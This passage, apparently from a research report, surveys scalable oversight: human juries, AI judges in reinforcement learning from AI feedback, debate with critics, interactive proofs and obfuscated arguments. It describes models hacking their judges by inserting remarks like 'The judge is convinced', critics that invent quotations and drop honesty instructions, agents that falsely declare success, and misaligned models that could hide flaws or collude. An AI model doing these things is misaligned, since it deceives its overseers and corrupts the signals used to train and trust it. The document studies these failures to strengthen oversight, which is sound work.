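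Liu and colleagues told their models which techniques to use, so they did not test whether models would learn them in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, gives some reason to expect that they would. In that paper, a model trained without an opponent to convince an AI judge learned to insert remarks such as "The judge is convinced".

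### Juries and shared mistakes

Using several judges might reduce the effect of any one person's mistakes. Carro and colleagues tested this with simulated juries. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their existing answers as votes. With a simple majority, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

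Most of that gain came from the debates. Individual participants were right about 61% of the time after reading them, so simple voting added about one point and weighted voting added about four. With 72 groups, neither difference is reliable. If three judges are each right 61% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote should be right about 66% of the time.

Discussion among the judges did not help either. In a separate condition, small groups read the debate and then discussed the question for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy stayed at about 62%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Judges would probably do better to vote without conferring.

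Weighting votes by confidence works only if confident people are more often right. This held in Carro and colleagues' experiment, where people who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, the most confident judges were right less than half the time, and confident judges were slightly more likely to side with the manipulated argument, so giving them more votes would have made the verdicts worse. The UK AI Security Institute lists weighting human judgements by confidence as an open research problem, and these two results suggest that whether it helps will depend on the task and on how the debaters argue.

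More basically, voting removes only the mistakes that judges don't share. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If a shared misconception makes them all wrong on the same fifth of the questions, the majority is still right only 80% of the time, and adding more judges with that misconception would not help.

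Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata build on this point in a 2026 paper on *judge hacking*, which means winning a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of being right. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, they show that such errors could let a dishonest debater win, and argue on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury could reduce the risk. The jurors have to make different mistakes for this to work. Three reviewers trained at the same company might all trust the same misleading sign of good code, and a debater that had learned about it would fool all three.

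Carro and colleagues' voting groups are a mild test of this idea, because their debaters defended statements the researchers had assigned and did not know what the judges believed. Voudouris and co-authors consider it crucial that a jury also hold up against a debater that searches for claims the jury gets wrong. None of the experiments with human juries described here tested this.

### What debate needs from its judges

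In debate, the judge must be right about the smaller questions that the original question reduces to, such as whether one line of code extends a session, but doesn't have to be able to answer the original question. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by the UK AI Security Institute, therefore lists good human input among the conditions needed to rely on debate to reward the right behaviour.

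It may not be enough for judges to be right about nearly all such questions. Another of the institute's posts, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, points out that the debaters influence which questions reach the judge. Suppose reviewers misjudge only 1% of the questions that normally come up about code. If trained debaters steered their arguments so that half of the final questions fell within that 1%, the reviewers would be wrong about half the time. Measuring the reviewers' accuracy on ordinary questions beforehand would not reveal this problem.

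The post suggests a way to make debates more robust. One debater, Alice, tries to establish a claim, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it and may overrule the human judge's answers on a small fixed share, say 1%, of all the questions a judge might face. In theory, Alice then wins only if her argument would hold even if the judge were wrong about any 1% of those questions. An argument that depended on a single human misconception would fail, because Bob could overrule the answers that rested on it.

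The method would also reject some true claims. A commenter on the post objects that the questions relevant to any one claim are a tiny fraction of all possible questions. If Bob could choose after hearing the claim, he might overrule every answer that supported it. Somebody must also decide what counts as the normal range of questions and estimate, without a list of correct answers, how often judges get them wrong.

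Developers can at least observe the questions that their own trained debaters ask judges to decide. They could take a sample of these questions and have a team of experts spend days on each one instead of minutes. If the ordinary judges disagreed with the experts much more often on these questions than on randomly chosen ones, that would suggest that the debaters had learned where the judges go wrong.

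## When the overseer is another model

Experts can spend days on a sample of questions, but not on each of the millions of outputs a model produces in training. So developers increasingly let another AI decide which outputs to reward. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF).

Software can grade some tasks without a judge, by comparing a maths answer with the true one or running tests on a piece of code. But in Google DeepMind's post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Zachary Kenton and their team point out that nearly every task has parts that such checks miss, such as whether code is easy to maintain. An agent's attempt at a long task can also run to millions of tokens, far too many for a person to read. The team expects today's models to supply the rewards for training the next generation, while people design the rules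 for judging and audit the results.

Human labels also take a lot of work. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that labelling 1,019 recordings of AI agents using computers took about 800 hours of human work, and estimates that training a judge takes about a hundred times as many labels.

### Errors that training can find

Unlike the human code reviewers described earlier, an AI judge doesn't grow lenient after a few hundred reviews. Still, Sun and colleagues found that rerunning the same judge on the same recording changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts. But many of its errors follow patterns, and a model in training can try an enormous number of answers on the same judge.

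Training can therefore lead to judge hacking, the exploitation of a judge's systematic errors, even if the model never plans it. Suppose 0.5% of a model's wrong solutions contain a certain reassuring phrase, and a judge accepts 90% of those but only 10% of the rest. The phrase is too rare to show up in a test of the judge, but training makes highly rewarded responses more common. In the idealisation used earlier for sycophancy, strong training (β = 10) would raise the share of wrong solutions containing the phrase from 0.5% to 94%. The judge would then accept about 85% of wrong solutions, although it had not changed.

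Such tricks may also be easier to learn than the task. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained models on maths problems and compared their rewards on practice problems and new ones. The gap was much wider when the reward was based on true answers than when it came from a judge. The researchers suggest that mathematical skills are specific to certain problems, while exploiting a weakness in the judge may work on all problems.

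### What audits of AI judges have found

Sun and colleagues tested 27 judges on their labelled recordings, 57% of which showed an agent failing its task. Each judge saw the agent's last five screenshots and its written reasoning and actions. The table gives the results for four judges, including the most accurate, Claude Opus 4.8. The human labellers had disagreed on most of the hard recordings.

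| Judge | All recordings: successes / failures accepted | Multiplier | Hard recordings: successes / failures accepted | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% / 11% | 8.2 | 70% / 30% | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% / 20% | 4.9 | 91% / 55% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97% / 31% | 3.1 | 91% / 83% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 100% / 54% | 1.9 | 99% / 99% | 1.0 |

The best judge's approval was much better evidence than approval from the people in the advice experiments, whose multipliers never exceeded 1.31. But most judges were lenient. Across all 27, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one, and the most common error was accepting a task the agent had left incomplete. In many of the hard failures, the agent ended by declaring success.

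Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely far more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots. Removing the agent's reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while showing different screenshots changed only 5% to 7%, no more than rerunning the judge did. The 22.7% figure is weaker evidence of misplaced trust than it seems, because the list of actions is a record of what the agent did. Removing only the reasoning changed 11.6% of verdicts and made judges 1.8 points less accurate, so the agent's explanations were slightly useful on average, even though they helped some failures pass.

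AI judges are not always lenient. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an AI judge compared GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with the official answers, which GPT-4o could not influence. The judge accepted 85% of the answers that people considered correct and only 3% of the others, making it about 26 times as likely to accept the former. If anything, it was too strict, and sometimes rejected correct answers that lacked detail.

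Audits often report a single accuracy or consistency score, which can hide whether a judge is lenient or strict. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. It also warns that clustered errors can raise a judge's consistency score.

AI judges also respond to things unrelated to an answer's quality. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) added the same harmless padding to answers and measured how much it affected judges comparing two answers. Their measure of this bias fell from 0.55 for the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, to about 0.13 for the MiniMax models, which were more accurate. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 32% of the smallest judge's verdicts and 12% to 15% of the MiniMax models'. The more accurate judges were less biased, but a model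 in training could still benefit from the remaining bias.

### Why more judges add little

If one judge makes errors that a model can exploit, a developer might try asking several judges. This helps only if the judges make different errors.

AI judges tend to err on the same cases. Yang and colleagues sampled several verdicts from the same judge and found correlations between errors of 0.66 to 0.97. Under their statistical model, if the correlation is 0.7, three judges that are each right 80% of the time would reach a correct majority only 80.5% of the time, compared with about 90% if their errors were independent. Panels of judges from different companies were also less accurate than they would have been with independent errors.

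In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) built every possible panel of three from their five best small judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%. Among the stronger judges Sun and colleagues tested, a vote of the top three added about one point. At least one judge in the pool was right for 99% of the recordings, but with only two possible verdicts, one must be right whenever judges disagree, and a developer without the true answer can't tell which.

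Even judges built in different ways share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models, which can reason before giving a verdict, with two "decision models" that only return probabilities for a fixed set of answers. The language models repeated 96% of one decision model's most confident errors and 87% of the other's. If the errors were independent, they would have repeated about half. Some of these verdicts may not have been wrong, because they were checked against human ratings and the raters did not always agree. But a second judge adds little protection if it nearly always repeats the first judge's most confident mistakes.

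### What sets the pace of judge hacking

These audits tested judges on outputs that no model had adapted to them. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) instead trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school maths problems. The judges, most of them larger than the model in training, saw each solution but not the true answer. The table shows the share of new problems that the model solved and the share of its answers that the judge accepted, before training and after 150 steps.

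| Model in training | Judge | Correct | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | OLMo, 1 billion | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| 0.5 billion | Qwen, 3 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| 0.5 billion | Qwen, 7 billion | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| 1.5 billion | Qwen, 3 billion | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
| 1.5 billion | Qwen, 7 billion | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |

The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one answer to a problem in which three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model works out each number correctly and explains every step, but then adds them up to 31 instead of 41. A hurried person might also miss this kind of fluent mistake.

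Rewarding correct answers instead raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges were probably the reason it had not improved before. The smaller model gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its accuracy may have stayed flat under the better judges for some other reason.

Researchers disagree about whether a judge's vulnerability to hacking depends on its own ability or on the gap between its ability and that of the model it is judging. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues take the second view, writing that the problem worsens when the judge is weaker than the model in training. If the gap matters, a judge that worked well for one generation of models might fail with the next, even if it were just as accurate on ordinary answers.

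Wang compared two pairings to test whether the gap between judge and model determines how soon the model fools the judge. The 3-billion-parameter judge was further ahead of its 0.5-billion-parameter model than the 7-billion judge was of its 1.5-billion model. If the gap determined the timing, the first pairing should have resisted hacking at least as long as the second, but the 0.5-billion model fooled its judge about 3.5 times sooner.

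The judge also seemed to affect how far the hacking eventually went. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training ended up accepting fewer wrong ones (a correlation of −0.69). The correlation with the gap was weaker, at −0.30, and could be due to chance. A judge's size did not reliably predict its resistance. Three judges from different families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ended up accepting between 37% and 85% of the wrong answers they would originally have rejected.

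Wang acknowledges that twelve pairings are too few to distinguish formally between the two explanations. The experiment also provides little evidence about the case that matters most for oversight, in which the judge is weaker than the model. Only one judge was smaller than the model in training, and it solved problems about as well as the model did.

### Training with a critic

Debate is another way to help a weak judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with AI judges on nine tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

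The most worrying result in these experiments came from open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it prefers. Judges were equally convinced whether that answer was right or wrong, so their approval didn't indicate whether it was right. In debates, judges accepted the stronger model's wrong choices much less often. But the models weren't being trained during the experiments, so they had no chance to learn the judge's weaknesses.

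Training experiments were rare in 2024, when *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael) reported that trained debaters made their judge more accurate. An earlier attempt had found no significant gain.

In August 2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tested whether a critic can prevent judge hacking during training. The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition maths problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that solved about 67% of the problems by itself and received no training. Both models are old now, but DeepMind expects developers to use the same arrangement, with an older model judging a newer one.

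In the one-player version, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The model's reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, a critic saw the solution and wrote a short reply before the judge voted. The critic's reward was the share of votes the solver lost. One model played both parts, under different instructions. The researchers used the true answers only for measurement, except in a third version that rewarded correct answers directly.

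| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while reward kept rising |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

With the judge alone, about 90% of the solver's solutions contained remarks in the judge's voice (see the previous section) less than a third of the way through training, and later nearly all did. The solver also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and sometimes declared that the problem itself was flawed. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it began to repeat the solver's steps instead of testing them. Its verdicts became steadily less accurate.

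With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver did not develop the same tricks. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and using true answers, but that gap was less than five points. Staying near peak accuracy matters more in practice, because a developer who has no true answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

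Slower training may explain part of this difference. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate version for stability, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. The solver therefore had less opportunity to learn how to fool the judge by any given step. This is probably not the whole explanation, because neither player seemed to improve after about 40% of training. A solver that was merely learning more slowly should have kept getting better at fooling the judge.

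Other ways of helping the judge did not work. When the judge compared two solutions instead of rating one, the solver hacked it faster. Making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered accuracy, and hacking eventually became worse. A tidier explanation may therefore not be easier to check.

### A critic can hack the judge too

The critic wins by getting solutions rejected, whether or not they are wrong. In early runs, the judge favoured long arguments, so the critic wrote longer and longer replies. It soon won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. The successful runs limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words.

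Even with these limits, the critic learned to use bold type and capitals and to demand that the judge reject the solution. It also made useful objections, such as pointing out steps the solver had skipped. At first it often conceded when a solution was correct. By the end, the reward had overridden its instructions, and it rarely conceded even when told to be honest and confirm correct solutions.

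The word limit is an awkward remedy because a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. A critic reviewing the login change could report the extra day in one sentence, but might not have room to explain a fault that arises only when three files interact.

DeepMind's researchers accept some dishonesty from the critic because they would keep only the solver after training. They care whether the solver's first answer becomes more accurate. They tested whether it still would with a weaker judge, which had no private reasoning and fewer than fifty words for its assessment. The critic then routinely invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. The solver still did better with this critic than with the judge alone. Letting the solver reply to the critic raised its accuracy further, almost to the level reached with the stronger judge. With the stronger judge,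 the reply made no difference.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) reported a more extreme version of the same behaviour in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems with a much smaller Llama model as judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In the longer of two debate formats, the critic learned to agree at first that the solution looked correct, then attack it in its last turn, when the solver could no longer answer.

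The solver still became more accurate, and with the weak judge it did better in debate than when it argued for its solution unopposed. The solver could improve because training compares different attempts at the same problem. If a judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 4% of wrong ones, correct solutions get more reward on average. But such a judge would be almost useless for approving real work, since it would reject nearly everything.

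Wells and colleagues blame the game's rules, which gave the critic the last word and no reason to be honest. They suggest penalising critics for false objections or having both sides make their final statements at the same time, but had tested neither remedy. Their results come from single training runs, and they had put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the unopposed solver. The gain also largely disappeared when the judge was as capable as the debaters.

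Both experiments started with models that had no reason to help each other deceive the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues told some solvers to give wrong answers, but training soon taught them to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. That is encouraging, but training can override an instruction much more easily than an aim the model already has. A misaligned model might also solve every training problem correctly because doing so served its aims. And if the same misaligned model were both solver and critic, the critic could let a harmful solution pass. DeepMind's team acknowledge that, even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try their hardest to win.

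### When a judge can use a critic

A critic is useful only if the judge uses its critiques well. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied this without training any of the models. One model solved a programming or logic problem, then a critic endorsed or disputed the solution and gave reasons. Unlike DeepMind's critic, this one was not rewarded for disagreeing. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this setup with open consultancy, which has no critic.

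Elasky and colleagues also checked how often the judge had worked through the problem itself when it reached a correct verdict. The last column of the table shows how much the critic improved a score that weights the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions equally.

| Solver and critic / judge | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
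| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | −0.2 points |

(Neither of the last two changes is statistically significant. With simpler instructions for the judge, the first gain fell to 7.3 points.)

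In the three pairings where the critic helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before. Accepting wrong solutions is the right error to reduce in training, because rewarding them reinforces bad reasoning.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for this benefit. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must verify the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. If a critic objects that expired sessions in the login case now last an extra day, the judge must look at the line of code rather than just note the concern and decide whom to believe. In the last two pairings, judges did much less checking of their own once they had a critic, much as people opened fewer documents when they also had an explanation.

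The two conditions always held or failed together, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the more capable models may simply have been better at everything. But the conditions may help explain why weaker AI judges did not consistently benefit from the debates that Carro and colleagues showed to people.

A single critique gave almost all of the benefit. Further rounds of argument changed few verdicts in the successful pairings and made no clear difference to the judge's score. On the programming problems, a second consultant helped less than a critic, so the critic's advantage did not come merely from giving the judge more to read. In the simplest useful procedure, then, one model answers, another checks the answer once, and the judge sees both.

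This finding may not carry over to training. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, imitated training by generating many outputs and keeping the ones that did best with the judge. When this led to judge hacking, more rounds of debate reduced it. Selecting better critiques as well as better solutions added little, which suggests that a fixed critic might be enough. But in DeepMind's preliminary training runs, fixed critics did no better than no critic. One possible reason is that training can teach the model new ways to fool the judge that a fixed critic hasn't been trained to counter, whereas selection only picks from outputs the model already produces.

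In successful pairings, the judge's final accuracy was within three points of the critic's, so an error that the critic missed would usually get past the judge too. In all five pairings, the critic and the judge came from the same developer. The discussion under *When does debate help a weak judge?* raises the possibility that such a critic misses the same errors as the judge, and the researchers planned to test critics from other model families. The audits found shared errors, which suggests that changing the family would help only partly. A developer could measure the overlap before training by giving the critic and the judge a set of wrong solutions and counting how many both accept.

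## Accepting a claim only on checks the overseer carries out

A critic gives the judge a second argument to weigh, but the judge still decides based on what the models write. Under a stricter rule, the overseer may use an explanation to decide where to look but not as evidence, and only checks that the overseer carries out can count in the output's favour. In the login case, the description might point the reviewer to the line that sets how long a session lasts. The reviewer then writes a test that logs in, moves the clock past the expiry time and tries to use the old session. If the session still works, the change fails, however good the description was.

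### A strong prover and a weak verifier

Computer scientists have studied this arrangement since the 1980s under the name *interactive proofs*. A powerful *prover*, which nobody trusts, tries to convince a much weaker *verifier* that a claim is true. The verifier asks questions, checks the replies and decides. A good protocol has two properties:

- *Completeness*: if the claim is true and the prover is honest, the verifier will very probably accept it.
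- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, the verifier will very probably reject it, whatever the prover says.

Suppose a model claims to have multiplied two tables of numbers, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Redoing the work in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. In a test named after the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds, the verifier picks a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies it by the second table and then the first, and checks whether multiplying it by the claimed product gives the same result. This takes about three million multiplications. A wrong product fails the test at least half the time, so it would pass ten such tests less than once in a thousand tries.

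The experiments with human judges measured how well particular models persuaded particular people, so a more persuasive model might do better. Soundness doesn't depend on how persuasive the prover is. For example, an explanation defending a wrong product doesn't change the probability that a random column will reveal the error.

### Counting only passed checks

Zhang and colleagues adapt interactive proofs to a person who is reviewing a model's answer and may make mistakes. Their protocol works as follows:

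1. The claim stays fixed, along with any records it refers to. If the model revises its answer, a new review begins.
2. The overseer decides in advance how high a chance of accepting a false claim they can tolerate, and how many rounds they have time for.
3. In each round, the overseer chooses a check, the model supplies the details it needs, and the overseer carries it out.
4. If a check fails, the overseer rejects the claim.
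5. If it passes, the evidence for the claim grows. The less likely a false claim was to pass, the more it grows.
6. The overseer accepts once the evidence reaches a threshold. If the rounds run out first, the overseer rejects the claim.

The evidence starts at 1, and each check the claim passes divides it by the highest probability that a false claim would pass that check. An overseer who tolerates a 5% chance of accepting a false claim needs the evidence to reach 20 (1 divided by 0.05). With the matrix test, each pass doubles the evidence, so five passes are enough. The overseer may also ask the model to clarify something, but the answer adds no evidence and uses up a round.

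Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays within the chosen limit for every strategy the model could use, including one that adapts to the overseer's questions. The guarantee depends on two error rates, which have to come from whoever applies the protocol:

- how often a false claim could pass a check that the overseer carries out correctly;
- how often the overseer could make a mistake in carrying it out.

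The first rate can come from the structure of the task, like the one-half in the matrix test. The second is harder to establish. If a person does the matrix test correctly 90% of the time and every mistake lets a wrong product through, a wrong product passes up to 55% of the time, and the overseer needs six passes instead of five.

Persuasion could still affect the second rate. That rate has to hold for every reply the model might give, including an accurate reply laid out so that the overseer misreads it. An average from earlier reviews with honest models would not establish that. Still, it is presumably harder to mislead someone about whether two times on a schedule overlap than about the whole schedule.

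The conference organiser from the first section shows how demanding the protocol can be. She lists 100 requirements for the schedule and checks one at random in each round. If the schedule has a single conflict, she has a 1% chance of picking it each time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if she does 90% of her checks correctly, the schedule must pass more than 300 checks to reach the 5% limit. If she had time for only 20, she would have to reject even a perfect schedule, because passing 20 checks raises the evidence only from 1 to 1.2. Going through the whole list twice would work better. It takes 200 checks and, if her mistakes are independent, misses the conflict 1% of the time.

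Longer reviews also make overseers more likely to reject true claims, since in each round the model may answer badly or the overseer may make a mistake. Small checks can still be worthwhile when they are much easier to do correctly than checking the claim directly. In one worked example, a person who multiplies two matrices directly accepts a wrong product at most 6.2% of the time. A person who runs five random tests instead accepts a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91.1% of the time. However, Zhang and colleagues assumed the difficulty of each task, and direct multiplication would also meet the 5% limit if it were half as hard as they assumed.

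Their simulations involved no people and used a procedure from *Trust but Verify* (2026), in which one language model challenges another's answer. The system treats the answer as reliable only if the challenger accepts it and the first model never changes it. The table shows how often answers met both conditions on two sets of multiple-choice questions, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and the harder Humanity's Last Exam.

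| Questions | Prover / verifier | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 15% | 4.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 4% | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 32% | 0.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 37% | 2.0 |

(A third pair on GPQA Diamond gave only eight false answers, too few to be informative.)

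Haiku's approval was useful evidence on the first set but worthless on the second, perhaps because Haiku lacked the knowledge to check the harder answers. When researchers told Sonnet to defend wrong answers on GPQA Diamond, Haiku accepted 6% to 9% of them. These verifiers carried out no prescribed checks and used no evidence threshold, so the experiments were closer to consultancy with an AI judge than to a test of the protocol. Nobody has measured how reliably people would carry out the checks.

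### Twenty checks of a 200-step argument

Suppose a model supports its conclusion with an argument of 200 steps, and the overseer has time to check 20 of them, chosen at random. Whether this is enough depends on how many steps would have to be wrong for the conclusion to be false.

| Wrong steps in the argument | Chance that 20 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 190 |
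| 5 | 41% | 90 |
| 20 | 89% | 27 |

Passing 20 checks multiplies the odds that a conclusion is true by about 9 if a false conclusion would need 20 wrong steps, but by only 1.1 if it would need just one. The overseer does the same work and finds no errors in both cases.

Mathematical proofs are usually fragile, since one invalid step can invalidate the whole argument. A conclusion drawn from many separate studies can be robust. A misaligned model defending a false claim would choose a fragile argument if the overseer let it, because a single wrong step is the hardest to find. Harmful code can be even harder to catch. If a login system admits an intruder only under one username, tests on almost any random sample of usernames will miss the flaw.

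In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) make this idea precise for tasks that depend on human judgement. They call a computation *robust* if its result stays the same when a small fraction of the judgements it relies on are wrong, and they construct protocols in which the verifier needs to check only a few of those judgements. The number of checks depends mainly on that fraction and very little on the length of the argument. For example, if a conclusion can be false only when at least a tenth of the steps are wrong, and it is false, then checking 29 random steps gives a 95% chance of finding a wrong one, even among a million steps.

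There is no general solution of this kind for fragile computations. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no protocol with a single prover can cover every task that relies on outside judgements. If the result depends on every judgement being right, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This helps only if those people make different mistakes.

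### Flaws that nobody can find

The overseer wouldn't need to check at random if somebody could point to the bad step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) analyses a form of debate in which one debater sets out a computation step by step, the other points to an alleged error, and the judge checks only that step. One check is then enough, even for a very long argument, if the second debater can find the error.

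Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this condition often fails. They had people debate physics problems in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often construct a long argument for a wrong answer, and both sides knew the argument contained a mistake but not where it was. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test shows that it has prime factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, arguing that there is no prime factor below a certain number and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without learning something about the factors. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting each range in two, almost every small range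 the judge might check will contain no factor.

The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct long argument. A judge who trusts long arguments unless somebody finds a flaw will therefore accept obfuscated ones, while distrusting long arguments would mean rejecting sound ones. Barnes and Christiano admit that the RSA example is easy to recognise as suspicious, but they found no similar warning sign in the physics arguments. Some of their honest arguments also needed the judge to be at least 99% sure of individual steps, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

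They concluded that an overseer can trust an argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only if it has many flaws. They also believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind. Experts often know things through experience and pattern recognition, and their reasons may differ greatly from an argument that a layperson could follow step by step. Even an expert who is right might therefore be unable to find the flaw in an opposing argument presented in that form.

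### Uncertainty as a defence

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. A *prover* breaks its claim into smaller claims, and an *estimator* states how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks a smaller claim whose estimate it thinks is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The two repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach a question that a person can judge. The prover's reward increases with the size of the error it correctly identifies.

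Suppose the prover defends a false claim by breaking it into ten smaller ones, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can answer that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. On that answer, the original claim is certainly false, although each smaller claim is 90% likely to be true. Whichever one the prover picks will usually be true, so the 90% estimate will usually be only 10 percentage points too low. If the prover breaks the claim it picked into ten more in the same way, the error shrinks to about 1 point. The prover can't gain from hiding the flaw, because it can't find the flaw either.

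Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win with a true claim and that an honest estimator can win on average against a false one, without needing vastly more computing power than the prover. The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The honest prover can answer every smaller question into which it breaks its claim.
- The argument is *stable*, which means that slightly changing the probabilities of the smaller claims can't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a few flawed studies won't overturn the majority.
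- The models are trained well enough to play close to their best strategies.
- The human judgements at the end are correct.

The estimator can defeat a false claim even when the argument is unstable, so the second assumption is needed only for true claims to win. A correct but unstable argument, such as a long mathematical proof, may therefore lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having software check the mathematical parts and using debate for the rest. Their limit on the estimator's computing also grows roughly eightfold with each additional claim in a breakdown, so the theory works only when a claim is broken into a few parts. The July 2026 version of their paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly.

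*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the result for the same class of problems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee against false claims is an average over many questions, so it gives little assurance to an overseer worried about one harmful output. The new guarantee holds for each question. The prover first breaks its claim into smaller ones. Its opponent then either wins by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, or picks one of the smaller claims at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument.

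In their example, a model claims that most published papers on a subject support a certain assumption. If it counts two thirds of the papers as supporting but there is no majority, it must have miscounted at least a quarter of the papers it counted as supporting. Checking one of these at random therefore reveals the false claim at least a quarter of the time. If the model instead counts 50 papers out of 99, a single mistake could overturn the conclusion, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the rules, the model loses if its argument is this sensitive to a mistake.

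The number of debates needed rises quickly when the argument has several layers. With a one-in-four chance at each of five layers, a single debate has a chance of at least 1 in 1,024 of catching the lie, so training would need thousands of debates about the same claim. That is still far fewer than the roughly 9.5 billion branches there would be to explore with 99 papers or other claims at each step. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and taking the answers. To do much better, researchers would have to assume something about how people judge.

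The 200-step argument that fails if any step is wrong would lose under these rules, even if all 200 steps were correct. An overseer can reasonably accept this, because 20 checks could not have distinguished a sound version of the argument from a flawed one. Both results are mathematical, though, and it is not yet known how well models would play these roles after training.

### Training models to be easier to check

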